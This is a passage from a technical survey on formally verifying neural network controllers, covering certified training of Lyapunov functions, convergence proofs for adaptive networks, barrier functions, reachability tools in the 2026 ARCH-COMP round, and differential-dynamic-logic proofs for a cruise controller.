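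The training condition mattered as much as the search. When V had to decrease everywhere in the quadrotor's box, the gradient search always found new counterexamples. Training succeeded when V had to decrease only where V < ρ. The stricter requirement could be met only if the whole box lay inside a region that V could certify, and the six-dimensional box was too large for that.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

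A network can have no counterexamples and still be hard to verify. In the small example, F is positive everywhere, but a verifier that uses intervals has to split the box to prove it. Counterexample training does not make verification easier, because it stops when the violations at individual states disappear.

Certified training reduces a sound upper bound on the violation of a stability condition over a box of states. The bound is computed by ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so training can follow its gradient. If the bound falls to zero or below, the condition holds at every state in the box, including unsampled ones.

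The bound on the full region is too loose to be useful at first, so Shi and colleagues start with tens of thousands of small boxes. After each pass through the data, they split the boxes that still fail. They try a cut along each state variable and keep the one that gives the lowest training loss. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million.

The training loss also needs a term that rewards a large certified region. Otherwise V could exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would satisfy the box condition but leave the region very small.

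At the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on at least 94% of the boxes for every plant. Alpha-beta-CROWN had to split the remaining boxes further, but starting from the training boxes saved it from repeating earlier work. For the 2D quadrotor, verification took 1.1 hours for the networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with counterexamples and 144 seconds for the new ones. Loading the training boxes reduced the 144 seconds to 49, so most of the gain came from the new networks. Li and colleagues report a smaller, fivefold gain on a 2D quadrotor.

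Training alone took less time than counterexample training for the two plants with two states, but more for the larger plants. For the 2D quadrotor, training and verification together took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 hours for counterexample training, although the certified region was much larger.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Dai and colleagues used very small networks, because every neuron made the mixed-integer problem harder:

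| Plant | States | Controller's hidden layers | V's hidden layers | Plant model's hidden layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 5, 5 | Up to 3 hours |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 7, 7 | 1 day |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 10, 10 | 3 days |

The times include training. For the pendulum, the researchers proved that V decreases for all angles in a full turn and for angular velocities between −5 and 5. They took the largest level set of V inside this box as the certified region. They called this region small, and simulated trajectories converged from many states outside it.

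Yang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this way of choosing the region. It does not rule out leaving the box in one step, so the level set might not be forward invariant. It also discards states unnecessarily. Suppose each step multiplies every coordinate by 0.9, the box is a square and V is the squared distance from the centre. The whole square is forward invariant, but the largest level set that fits inside it is a circle, which covers 79% of the area. The loss grows quickly with dimension, as a ball fills about 8% of a cube in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. The box condition can certify the whole square because it checks that the next state stays inside.

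Their 2024 work also added output feedback, in which the controller receives sensor readings instead of the true state. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from the readings, so the proof has to cover the estimation errors as extra state variables. For a quadrotor that senses only distances to the ground by lidar, the proof covers four physical variables and four errors.

Shi and colleagues compared the two 2024 methods on the same plants. The controllers had two to four layers of eight neurons. For the two plants with two states, V was a network with hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons, and for the quadrotors it was quadratic. In the table, "volume" is the estimated size of the certified region in the units of the plant's state variables, so it is comparable only within a row. The times are for verification alone:

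| Plant | States | Yang and colleagues: volume | Time | Shi and colleagues: volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 33 seconds | 505 | 1.8 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 18.3 | 39 seconds | 20.8 | 3.0 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 6.26 | 94 seconds | 12.2 | 5.3 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 hours | 54.4 | 49 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 hours |

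In the last row the region is 164 times larger by volume, which in eight dimensions makes it less than twice as wide in each direction. It still covers only about 0.1% of its box, compared with about 1% for the six-state quadrotor and 88% for the pendulum. Shi and colleagues estimated these volumes by counting grid points inside each region. The stability proof does not depend on the estimates.

Certified training also worked on a pole balanced on a cart, which has four states, and on a model of a vertical take-off aircraft, which has six. Verification took 2.7 seconds for the pole and 16 seconds for the aircraft.

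Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, concentrate on the form of V. In 2021 the solver had to check that V was positive as well as that it decreased. Yang and colleagues avoided the first check by building V from absolute values or squares. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also guarantee that V is positive, and one of their designs limits how fast it can grow. It has the form

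V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|²

where G is a network whose construction keeps |G(x) − G(0)| between m|x| and M|x|, for chosen positive numbers m and M. V therefore lies between m²|x|²/2 and M²|x|²/2. These are the two quadratic bounds that the previous section needed to turn a decrease in V into a bound on the distance from the equilibrium.

The ratio of M to m also limits the shape of the certified region. Every region V < c contains a ball of radius √(2c)/M and fits inside a ball of radius √(2c)/m. If M and m are nearly equal, the region has to be nearly round, so it can cover only a small part of the true region of attraction when that region is long and thin.

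Their verifier combines the two main methods. It divides the box into cells, uses alpha-beta-CROWN to compute linear bounds on the plant, and encodes the networks exactly with binary variables. To rule out jumps out of the box, they calculate a larger box that contains every possible next state and find the smallest value of V in the region between the two boxes. A trajectory that starts in the inner box with V below this value cannot jump into that region, because V would have to rise. After a successful proof, they enlarge the box one ring at a time without retraining.

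They tested this on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, both with two states, and found advantages for the structured functions, especially the one with two quadratic bounds. However, the squared form makes the solver's problem harder. The check also leaves out a small area around the equilibrium, so it does not establish asymptotic stability.

### An error in the checking code

A "verified" result covers only the region the program checked, which may not be the intended one. Yang and colleagues found this error in a proof that Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 for the vertical take-off aircraft. Wu and colleagues meant to check a box in which all six state variables run from −1 to 1, except for a small cube around the equilibrium where all six are below 0.1 in absolute value. To leave out this cube, the code should have required the largest of the six absolute values to be at least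 0.1. It used the smallest instead, so it skipped every state in which any variable was below 0.1 in absolute value.

The exception was meant to cover one millionth of the box, but the code left out about 47% of the box, including every state in which the aircraft was level, however fast it was moving. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this plant. The mistake did not affect the mathematics of the method, and the solver's result was correct for the problem it was given. An independent group found the mistake because the code was public.

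### What limits the size of the system

The number of state variables is the main obstacle for methods that split the box. Cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes with two variables, a million with six and a trillion with twelve. Branch-and-bound avoids unnecessary splitting, but the number of boxes still grows steeply. Shi and colleagues report that the verifier examined 12 boxes for the pendulum with a strong motor, 154 million for the 2D quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar. These counts exclude the splitting done in training.

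The 12-state quadrotor from 2021 is still the largest plant in this line of work. Its proof covers a learned, piecewise-linear model with 20 hidden neurons. Later proofs use the equations of motion directly, but their plants have at most eight states. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the internal neurons as well as on the state, which would make the number of state variables matter less. A controller that reads camera images would have thousands of inputs, and Yang and colleagues leave such controllers to future work.

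Instead of looking for V, an engineer can calculate a box that contains every possible next state, then a box for the step after that, and so on. Each box includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and the next calculation has to allow for them, so the excess can build up over a long horizon.

Take a system with two state variables that turns the state by 45 degrees around the equilibrium at every step and brings it 10% closer. A square of starting states becomes a smaller, tilted square, but the upright box around it is 27% wider than the original. Repeating the calculation from each new box gives, after ten steps, a box about 11 times as wide as the first. Judged by the boxes alone, the system looks unstable, although every trajectory is then within 35% of its original distance from the equilibrium. The engineer could treat all ten steps as one formula, which is exact for this linear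 system, but with a neural network the formula would be ten times as long and the errors from each neuron would accumulate. If V is the squared distance from the equilibrium, checking a single step is enough to prove that the system is stable.

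## Convergence proofs for training and for networks that adapt in use

The verifiers described so far check a network whose weights have stopped changing. Training produced those weights, and in some controllers learning continues while the plant runs. Researchers publish convergence proofs for both kinds of learning, but they use the word for three different claims:

- Loss convergence: training approaches a minimum of its loss, the number that measures the network's errors on the training data.
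- Weight convergence: the weights of an adapting network approach correct values.
- State convergence: the plant's state approaches its target, or the tracking error, meaning the state minus a moving target, approaches zero.

Only state convergence describes what the plant does, and it does not follow from the other two. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) from the earlier sections has an actuator that cannot push harder than 1. From x = 2.1, a full push toward zero leads to 2.15. An estimator that knows the size of the push can calculate the correct growth factor after this one step, (2.15 + 1)/2.1 = 1.5, but the state still grows forever.

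Loss convergence does not imply weight convergence either. Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, give the example of a network that outputs w₁w₀x. Doubling one weight and halving the other leaves every output unchanged, so even a loss of zero does not determine the weights.

### What training theorems guarantee

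Gradient descent changes the weights w by −η∇L(w) at each step, where L is the loss and η is the step size. Suppose that the gradient never changes by more than M times the change in the weights. If η is at most 1/M, every step satisfies

L(w(t+1)) ≤ L(w(t)) − (η/2)|∇L(w(t))|²

The loss cannot fall below zero, so these decreases cannot add up to more than the initial loss. After T steps, at least one gradient must therefore satisfy |∇L|² ≤ 2L(w(0))/(ηT). Training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be the best possible network, a local minimum with a high loss, or a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some directions. The proof also assumes that each step uses all the training data. A proof for training on random batches needs further assumptions about the noise, and ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption at their kinks.

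Stronger theorems exist for very wide networks. They assume random initial weights of a suitable size, sufficiently distinct training inputs, a small step size, and layers whose width grows as a power of the number of training points. Under these conditions, gradient descent very probably brings the training loss to zero at a geometric rate, because each weight barely has to change and the outputs therefore depend almost linearly on the changes in the weights. These theorems do not cover networks as small as the controllers in the previous section, which had at most 16 neurons in a layer, partly so that a verifier could analyse them.

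Even zero training loss would leave the closed loop open to question. Suppose that a network learns the command u = −x for the plant above from five examples, at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The function

u = −x + 0.1 sin(2πx)

matches all five exactly and is never wrong by more than 0.1 elsewhere. But near zero the sine term is about 0.63x, so each step multiplies the state by about 1.13. The equilibrium is unstable, and the state drifts away to settle near 0.18 or −0.18. Ten times as many examples would not rule this out, because a wiggle with a tenth of the height and a tenth of the wavelength has the same slope at zero. The state would then settle ten times closer to zero, which may be good enough in practice, but the requirement of asymptotic stability would still fail. A low loss limits the errors at the training points, whereas stability near an equilibrium depends on the slope.

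### An adaptive controller with one weight

The simplest adaptive controller has a single adjustable number. Let the plant be

x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the rate of change of x and the engineer does not know the constant a. The controller keeps an estimate â of it and uses

u = −kx − âx,  â′ = γx²

The term −âx is meant to cancel the plant's own growth, −kx pulls the state back to zero, and γ is the learning rate. To prove that the state converges, take a function of both the state and the estimation error:

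V = x²/2 + (a − â)²/(2γ)

The closed loop is x′ = (a − â)x − kx. Differentiating V gives

V′ = x·x′ − (a − â)â′/γ = (a − â)x² − kx² − (a − â)x² = −kx²

The unknown a has disappeared because the designer chose the learning rule to cancel it. Engineers usually derive such rules by writing down V first, then picking the rule that removes the term they cannot evaluate.

V never rises, so x and â stay bounded. V can fall by at most its starting value, so the integral of kx² over all time is finite. A quantity must tend to zero if its rate of change is bounded and the integral of its square is finite, so x tends to zero.

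The argument does not extend to â, because V′ is zero whenever x is zero, whatever the estimate. Take a = 1, k = 2, γ = 1, x(0) = 1 and â(0) = 0. Then x′ = −(1 + â)x and â′ = x², and dividing one equation by the other shows that the trajectory follows a circle:

x² + (1 + â)² = 2

When x reaches zero, â is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, but the true value is 1. If x(0) = 2 instead, the estimate ends at about 1.24, and it ends at exactly 1 only if x(0) = √3. The final estimate therefore depends on how far the plant started from its target as well as on the value of a.

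The controller needs only enough total feedback, k + â > a, and learning stops when the state settles. In this example k alone is large enough. With k = 0.5, the state would grow without bound if there were no learning, and from x(0) = 1 the estimate ends at 1.62. In both cases the control works, but an engineer who used â to diagnose the plant would be wrong.

### Persistent excitation

Estimates do converge if the plant keeps moving in a sufficiently varied way. For example, if an unknown constant push d is added, so that x′ = ax + d + u, the controller must estimate both a and d. If it holds the state at 1, the plant's behaviour depends only on the sum a + d, so a = 1 and d = 0.5 produce the same data as a = 0.2 and d = 1.3. If the target keeps moving between 0 and 1, the two cases produce different data.

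Persistent excitation makes this precise. Let μ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown numbers, here (x, 1). Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, state the condition as

∫ μμᵀ dτ ≥ αI over every interval from t to t + T

for some fixed α > 0 and T > 0, where I is the identity matrix. In other words, every weighted combination of the signals, with weights of total length 1, must have a squared size that adds up to at least α in every window of length T. When x stays at 1, the combination x − 1 is always zero and the condition fails.

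For a network with 20 adjustable output weights, μ has 20 entries, and the plant has to move enough to distinguish 20 directions in every window for as long as it runs. This conflicts with the purpose of most controllers. An autopilot meant to keep an aircraft straight and level would have to keep disturbing the aircraft to learn about it. Emami and colleagues explain that in practice engineers perturb the system at the start, let the weights converge and then begin normal control. This excites the system for a limited time, which may be enough if the plant never changes, but engineers usually use an adapting network because the plant may change.

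### Approximation error and ultimate bounds

The one-weight controller has exactly the right form for its plant, and only the value of a is missing. A network seldom has this advantage. Emami and colleagues write the unknown part of the plant's dynamics as

Δ(x) = W*ᵀμ(x) + ε

Here μ(x) is the output of the network's hidden layer, W* is the best possible set of output weights, and ε is the error that remains even with those weights. They assume that |ε| never exceeds some number ε_M. With the same kind of learning rule as before, and e for the tracking error, they obtain

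V′ = −eᵀ(k₁e − ε)

V is certain to fall only while |e| exceeds ε_M/k₁, so results for adapting networks usually give an ultimate bound, a distance within which the tracking error eventually stays, instead of convergence to zero.

The inequality does not by itself prove such a bound, because V may rise inside the band, and V includes the weight error, which the inequality does not limit there. For example, adding a constant push of 0.1 that the one-weight controller has no term for gives x′ = −(1 + â)x + 0.1. Since â′ = x², the estimate â can never decrease, and the push keeps x from reaching zero. The estimate passes 2 within a thousand seconds, reaches about 13 after 100,000 seconds, and grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

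An observer watching only the state would see steady improvement, because x shrinks as the feedback grows. But if the real actuator responds a tenth of a second late, the loop becomes unstable when k + â passes about 15, after roughly 26 hours of smooth operation. The oscillations increase x², which makes the estimate rise even faster.

### Safeguards on the weights

Emami and colleagues describe several changes to the learning rule that prevent this drift. They tested three on a simulation of a NASA transport aircraft, with a network of 20 hidden neurons. The last column gives the increase in the mean pitch-rate error over the unmodified rule:

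| Safeguard | How it works | Drawback | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Learning stops while the tracking error is small | The threshold depends on ε_M, which is often unknown | 66% |
| Projection | Each weight stops at a preset limit | The designer has to know limits that contain good weights | Not tested |
| Sigma-modification | Every weight decays towards zero at a constant rate | The network forgets, even when the weights were right | 60% |
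| e-modification | Weights decay at a rate proportional to the tracking error | Large oscillating disturbances can reduce performance | 19% |

The weights appeared to settle without any safeguard in this simulation, so it shows the drawbacks of the safeguards but not what they prevent. The researchers had to use 70 neurons to observe drift. The decay that NASA's engineers added to the revised F-15 controller serves the same purpose as these safeguards.

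For the one-weight controller, it is easy to see how sigma-modification produces a real ultimate bound. The learning rule becomes â′ = γ(x² − σâ), with a small constant σ. If ε is the unmodelled push, V now satisfies

V′ ≤ −cV + C,  with c the smaller of k and γσ, and C = ε²/(2k) + σa²/2

V therefore decreases whenever it is above C/c, and since V includes the weight error, both x and â stay bounded. Eventually |x| stays below any bound larger than √(2C/c).

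With k = 2, γ = 1, a = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 1.02, which is correct but eleven times the value of 0.09 at which the state settles. The model would meet a requirement to stay within 0.2, but this proof could not show that it does. Raising the learning rate to 20 reduces the bound to 0.23, but Emami and colleagues warn that fast learning can saturate the actuators and excite dynamics that the model leaves out.

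The term σa²/2 in C remains even if ε is zero, and sometimes the state does fail to reach zero. With k = 0.5 and no push, the decay keeps removing the feedback that the plant needs, and the state settles at 0.22, whereas the unmodified rule would have brought it to zero.

Digital controllers update the weights in steps, so the exact cancellation in V′ no longer holds and the proof needs another condition. In the discrete-time proof by Emami and colleagues, the learning rate multiplied by the squared size of μ must stay below a limit that is less than 1. A continuous-time proof has no such limit, so an engineer who programs its learning rule on a flight computer needs the discrete-time version.

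### Adapting every layer of a deep network

In the proofs above, only the output weights change, and the network's output is linear in them. A weight in an inner layer has a nonlinear effect. The usual solution, as *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes it, is to expand the network around its current weights θ̂:

Φ(x, θ*) = Φ(x, θ̂) + Φ′(x, θ̂)(θ* − θ̂) + remainder

where θ* stands for the ideal weights and Φ′ for the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. Φ′ takes over the role of μ, and the proof treats the remainder as one more bounded disturbance. V also keeps its form. In *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025), it is a sum of terms for the robot's errors and squared weight errors for the layers.

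The remainder grows with the square of the weight error, so it is bounded only if the weight error is, which is what the proof is meant to establish. Hart and colleagues avoid this circularity by restricting the starting conditions. If the initial errors lie within a certain set and the gains are large enough, the errors cannot leave a larger set in which all the bounds hold. The plant's state must also stay in a bounded region, because a network approximates a function well only on such a region. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) states this condition for plants with random disturbances. The result is local, like most of those for fixed networks, but the restriction on starting points now also covers the initial weights. Nobody can check how far these are from the ideal weights, because the ideal weights are unknown.

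Hart and colleagues mainly aim to identify the plant without persistent excitation. Their controller learns from stored recent measurements as well as from the current error. The plant has the form x″ = f(x, x′) + u, where f is unknown but smooth, and positions and velocities are measured. The activations must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU. If the stored data distinguish all the weights, the tracking error and the weight error shrink exponentially to an ultimate bound that depends on the approximation error, the size of the permitted weights and the data.

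The researchers simulated two plants for 100 seconds each, with a small tanh network that had two neurons per layer, and compared the method with a controller that did not store data. These are the results for one of the plants on a circular path, with the better of their two learning rules:

| Root-mean-square error | Stored data | No stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.0144 rad | 0.0146 rad |
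| Estimate of f along the path | 0.41 N | 1.56 N |
| Estimate of f at random points elsewhere | 0.35 N | 1.55 N |

The tracking errors are almost the same, although one controller's model of the plant is nearly four times as accurate. As in the one-weight example, good tracking is weak evidence that the network has learned the plant.

The simulations support the theorem less directly than they appear to in the figures. The theorem requires that, from some time onward, the stored data always distinguish all the weights. Hart and colleagues report that this held at least once on the circular path. On a second path, one of the two learning rules never met the condition, yet its estimate of f was much better than without stored data. The store also held only the last two seconds of measurements, so informative data soon drop out once the plant stops moving. The condition can then lapse, which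 comes close to requiring persistent excitation after all.

The definition of the ideal weights causes another problem. Hart and colleagues choose the θ* that minimises the error in f plus a penalty σ|θ|². They note that a large enough σ makes this loss convex, with a single minimum, but warn that a large σ also makes the network fit badly. In their own example, w₁w₀x, if f(x) = x and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is (1 − w₁w₀)² + σ(w₁² + w₀²). This is convex around w₁ = w₀ = 0, a point that their search region always contains, only if σ is at least 1. The minimum is then at zero and the "ideal" network outputs zero for every input, so convergence to the neighbourhood of θ* would be worth little.

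Other recent proofs have similar assumptions and conclusions. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) adapts one selected layer after a fault, assumes that constant ideal weights exist for that layer, and proves an ultimate bound on the tracking error. This assumption suits a control surface that jams once better than damage that keeps worsening. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random exploration that decreases as learning progresses, and its bounds on the tracking and weight errors hold with a stated probability.

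Some of these controllers have flown. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports a 240-second outdoor flight in which a quadrotor followed a path while its transformer network learned without any earlier training. The tracking error peaked at about 1.5 metres, fell within some ten seconds to between 0.1 and 0.3 metres, and stayed in that range. The paper presents this as validation of its ultimate bound. The flight shows that the controller works on real hardware outdoors, but it does not test the theorem, because the error is bounded in any flight that does not end in a crash. A test would need to compare the measured error with a bound calculated before take-off.

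### Convergence by a deadline

A requirement such as "within 0.05 of the target after three seconds, and from then on" is stronger than convergence. The one-weight controller can meet or miss it while the same theorem applies. The table uses k = 2, x(0) = 1 and â(0) = 0 throughout:

| a | Learning rate γ | Largest x | Time until x stays below 0.05 | Final estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 seconds | 0.41 |
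| 5 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 seconds | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 30 | 3.7 seconds | 6.0 |

V′ = −2x² in all three rows. In the last row, the state grows to thirty times its starting value before the controller has learned enough to bring it back. V falls even while the state grows, because the shrinking estimation error lowers V by more than the growing state raises it.

V does give a limit on the peak. Since x²/2 cannot exceed the initial V, the state cannot exceed √(x(0)² + a²/γ) when the estimate starts at zero. For the last row, this limit is 50. An engineer who knows that a is at most 5 can therefore prove a safety limit, though a loose one. V does not give a settling time as directly, because V′ contains no term that shrinks the estimation error. Sigma-modification adds such a term and so gives a rate of convergence, but only down to the ultimate bound. Mackall and colleagues list the "time to adapt"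 among the things to check when testing adapting networks, separately from the stability proof.

In 2005, researchers at the University of Kent tried to prove that a neural network would learn its task by a deadline. They used a model checker, a program that explores every run of a finite description of a system. They described each neuron as a small machine that receives inputs, takes five units of time to compute, sends its output and adjusts its weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network. The network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and it had to learn exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is true. They counted learning as successful when every output was on the correct side of 0.5.

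Learning had to succeed within 5,000 time units, and the outputs had to remain correct during all further training. In the earlier notation, this requirement is F≤5000 G success, the same form as the pendulum's settling deadline. The model checker, Uppaal, could not handle nested temporal operators, so the researchers added another machine that moves to a "fail" state if the outputs are ever wrong after the deadline. Uppaal proved that this state is unreachable.

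The proof covers one tiny network with a learning rate of 0.05, starting weights around 0.2 and a fixed set of training patterns. There is no plant, so the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs. The result is surprising and would be worth repeating, because the deadline leaves each neuron time for at most 1,000 updates and backpropagation usually needs many more for this task at such a low learning rate. Convergence by a deadline is the right property for a controller that has to relearn after damage, because a requirement to converge "eventually" could be met after the aircraft had already crashed.

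### Proofs that cover changing weights

A stability proof for a fixed network covers only one set of weights, so Mackall and colleagues have the reviewer verify that loading the network into the system does not change those weights. If the network adapts in use, such a proof no longer applies after the first update.

Checking that each new set of weights is stable would not be enough to show that the adapting system is stable. The previous sections used a system with a position p and a speed q, in which p(t+1) = 2q(t) and q(t+1) = 0. Suppose that one set of weights produces this behaviour and another produces the reverse, p(t+1) = 0 and q(t+1) = 2p(t). With either set held fixed, every state reaches zero within two steps. If learning switches between them at every step, starting with the first, a state with p = 0 and q = 1 goes to p = 2, then q = 4, then p = 8, and keeps doubling.

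One solution is to include the learning rule in the proof, as the V for the one-weight controller does. Such a proof depends on the exact rule, so if a programmer later adds a dead zone, changes the update interval or lets the weights arrive late, the terms no longer cancel and someone has to redo the derivation.

The alternative is to find a single V that falls for every permitted set of weights, and to use projection to keep the weights within the permitted range. Stability then doesn't depend on the learning rule. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) with the controller u = −wx and no actuator limit, V = x² falls by at least 10% at every step for any w between 0.56 and 2.44, so the weight can change in any direction at every step within that range without endangering stability. A verifier can check such a condition by treating the weights as extra inputs, but each weight adds a dimension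 to the box that the verifier has to split, so this is practical only for a few weights.

With projection, however, the network can adapt only to plants for which the permitted weights are suitable. If damage raises the plant's growth factor from 1.5 to 3.5, stability requires a weight above 2.5, which projection will prevent the network from reaching.

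## Matching requirements to proofs, with a small controller worked through

Different requirements on a fixed network need different proofs:

| Requirement | Proof | Condition to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the equilibrium | Lyapunov function | V falls at every step in a forward invariant set | It gives no deadline, or a very late one |
| Never enter a forbidden set | Barrier function | h never falls below zero | The state may make no progress towards its target |
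| Reach a target by a deadline | Reachability analysis | A set containing every possible state lies inside the target in time | The computed sets tend to grow, and the proof covers a limited time |
| Reach a target by a deadline | Proved decay rate | V is small enough at the deadline | The guaranteed time can be many times the real one |
| Keep the network's output within limits | Direct verification | Sound bounds on the output hold for all permitted inputs | It ignores the plant |

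A controller can provably meet one kind of requirement and still fail another. For example, a network that always outputs zero meets any limit on the size of its torque, but it lets the pendulum fall over.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is zero or positive on a set C of states and negative outside it. C must contain every starting state and no forbidden state. For a continuous-time closed loop ẋ = f(x, π(x)), the engineer checks that

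∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) for every x in C

for some α > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes along a trajectory. Deep inside C, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero towards the edge. A trajectory that starts with h = 5 still has h of at least 5e^(−αt) at time t, so it never leaves C.

If a trajectory can start exactly on the edge, the gradient of h must also be nonzero there. Otherwise h(x) = −x² would pass the check for the system ẋ = 1, even though the state leaves C immediately. Here C is the single point 0, where both sides of the inequality are zero.

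In discrete time, the condition is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. Any Lyapunov function V gives a barrier function h = ρ − V, but a barrier function does not need an equilibrium. For example, a pendulum can swing forever between −0.4 and 0.4 radians and still satisfy "never lean beyond 0.5 radians".

Li and colleagues also describe control barrier functions, which require at least one permitted command at each state to satisfy the inequality. If the command enters the plant model linearly, the best command is at a corner of the permitted range, so the verifier only has to check the corners. Like a realizability check, this shows that a safe controller exists, but not that the trained network is one.

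Researchers often find h by training a network. For ReLU networks, which have no gradient at their kinks, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes a different condition. The velocity at each edge point must lie in the tangent cone of C, which is roughly the set of directions that do not lead out of C.

Checking h is also hard. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods assume full knowledge of the plant and rely on satisfiability solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the solver with linear bounds and handles much larger networks. The paper proves only that the state stays in C, and leaves proofs of reaching a target to future work.

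### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states X₀ and computes sets X₁, X₂ and so on, where X_k contains every state possible at step k. To prove that the state avoids a forbidden set up to step T, the engineer checks that none of the sets up to X_T overlaps it. To prove that the state reaches a target by step T, the engineer checks that at least one of these sets lies inside the target.

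If X_T only partly overlaps the target, the result is "unknown", because the states outside it may be ones that the plant cannot reach.

The proof normally ends at step T. It extends to all later steps if one of the computed sets lies inside an earlier one, since the states then stay within the sets already computed. For a settling requirement, it's often easier to prove separately that the target is forward invariant.

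### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them each year on shared benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. Every requirement has a time limit. These four benchmarks show the range of results:

| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
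| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead starts braking | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor with 12 states | Reach a band of altitudes and stay there, within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes, and a third could not decide |
| Pole on a cart | Stay within 0.001 of the target position and angle between 8 and 10 seconds | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
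| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

For the pole, the tool CORA reduced the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original set's volume.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its nonlinear speed limit, which is 0.2 + 0.002054 times the distance to the target. The starting set also leaves little room for error, because the fastest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit at the closest starting position, 99 from the target, is 0.403. A computed set that is slightly too large therefore crosses the limit almost immediately. The tool JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds after halving the range of starting velocities.

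The outcome can also depend on how the tool models the loop. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between readings. Three tools proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, cannot model a command held between readings, so it modeled the network as responding continuously and found a violation. On an attitude-control benchmark, the report's results table lists a violation for immrax, but the report's text describes a successful proof.

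In an aircraft-avoidance benchmark, the network tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. For one starting descent rate, two tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle option, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The proof for the middle option is of little use without a reason to expect pilots to choose it.

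Results for two controllers are comparable only if both controllers are held to the same requirement. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "less robust" passes, but it only has to keep all angles and angular velocities between −1.7 and 2. The one labelled "more robust" fails against a narrower range of −1.5 to 1.5.

The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The proved and unproved cases are nearly the same as in 2025. JuliaReach has become much faster on several benchmarks, while the other three tools take about as long as before.

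### Deriving the network's specification from a proved control model

A cruise controller has to be safe on a trip of any length, so a proof that covers only five seconds is not enough. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoid the time limit by reusing a proof about a simpler controller. They use differential dynamic logic, which can describe programs that combine control decisions with differential equations, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for that logic.

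The simpler controller is a control envelope, which permits a range of actions in each state instead of choosing one. In their example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it is closing), and a the rate at which v changes. The published formulas are inconsistent about the sign of a; here, a positive a means braking. The controller decides at least every T seconds and can brake at a rate of up to B. The method has three steps:

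1. Prove that the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof uses an invariant, p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v². Full braking uses up v²/(2B) of the gap, so the invariant means that braking can still prevent a crash. (At exact equality the cars would just touch, so the inequality should be strict.)
2. Derive a formula for the permitted actions. Full braking is always permitted. Any other a must leave enough room to brake at the next decision, which requires 2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)². A further condition rules out contact between decisions.
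3. Verify that the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

The last step concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so the verifier does not have to follow the car through time. Teuber and colleagues prove that if this step succeeds, the car controlled by the network is also safe for unlimited time.

Take B = 100, T = 0.1, a gap of 5 and v = −25. The invariant holds, because 2 × 100 × 5 = 1,000 is more than 25² = 625. An action is permitted if

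500 + a > (0.1a − 25)²

which requires a to be above about 21.6. In this part of the state space, one of their trained networks made a wrong choice that led to a simulated crash.

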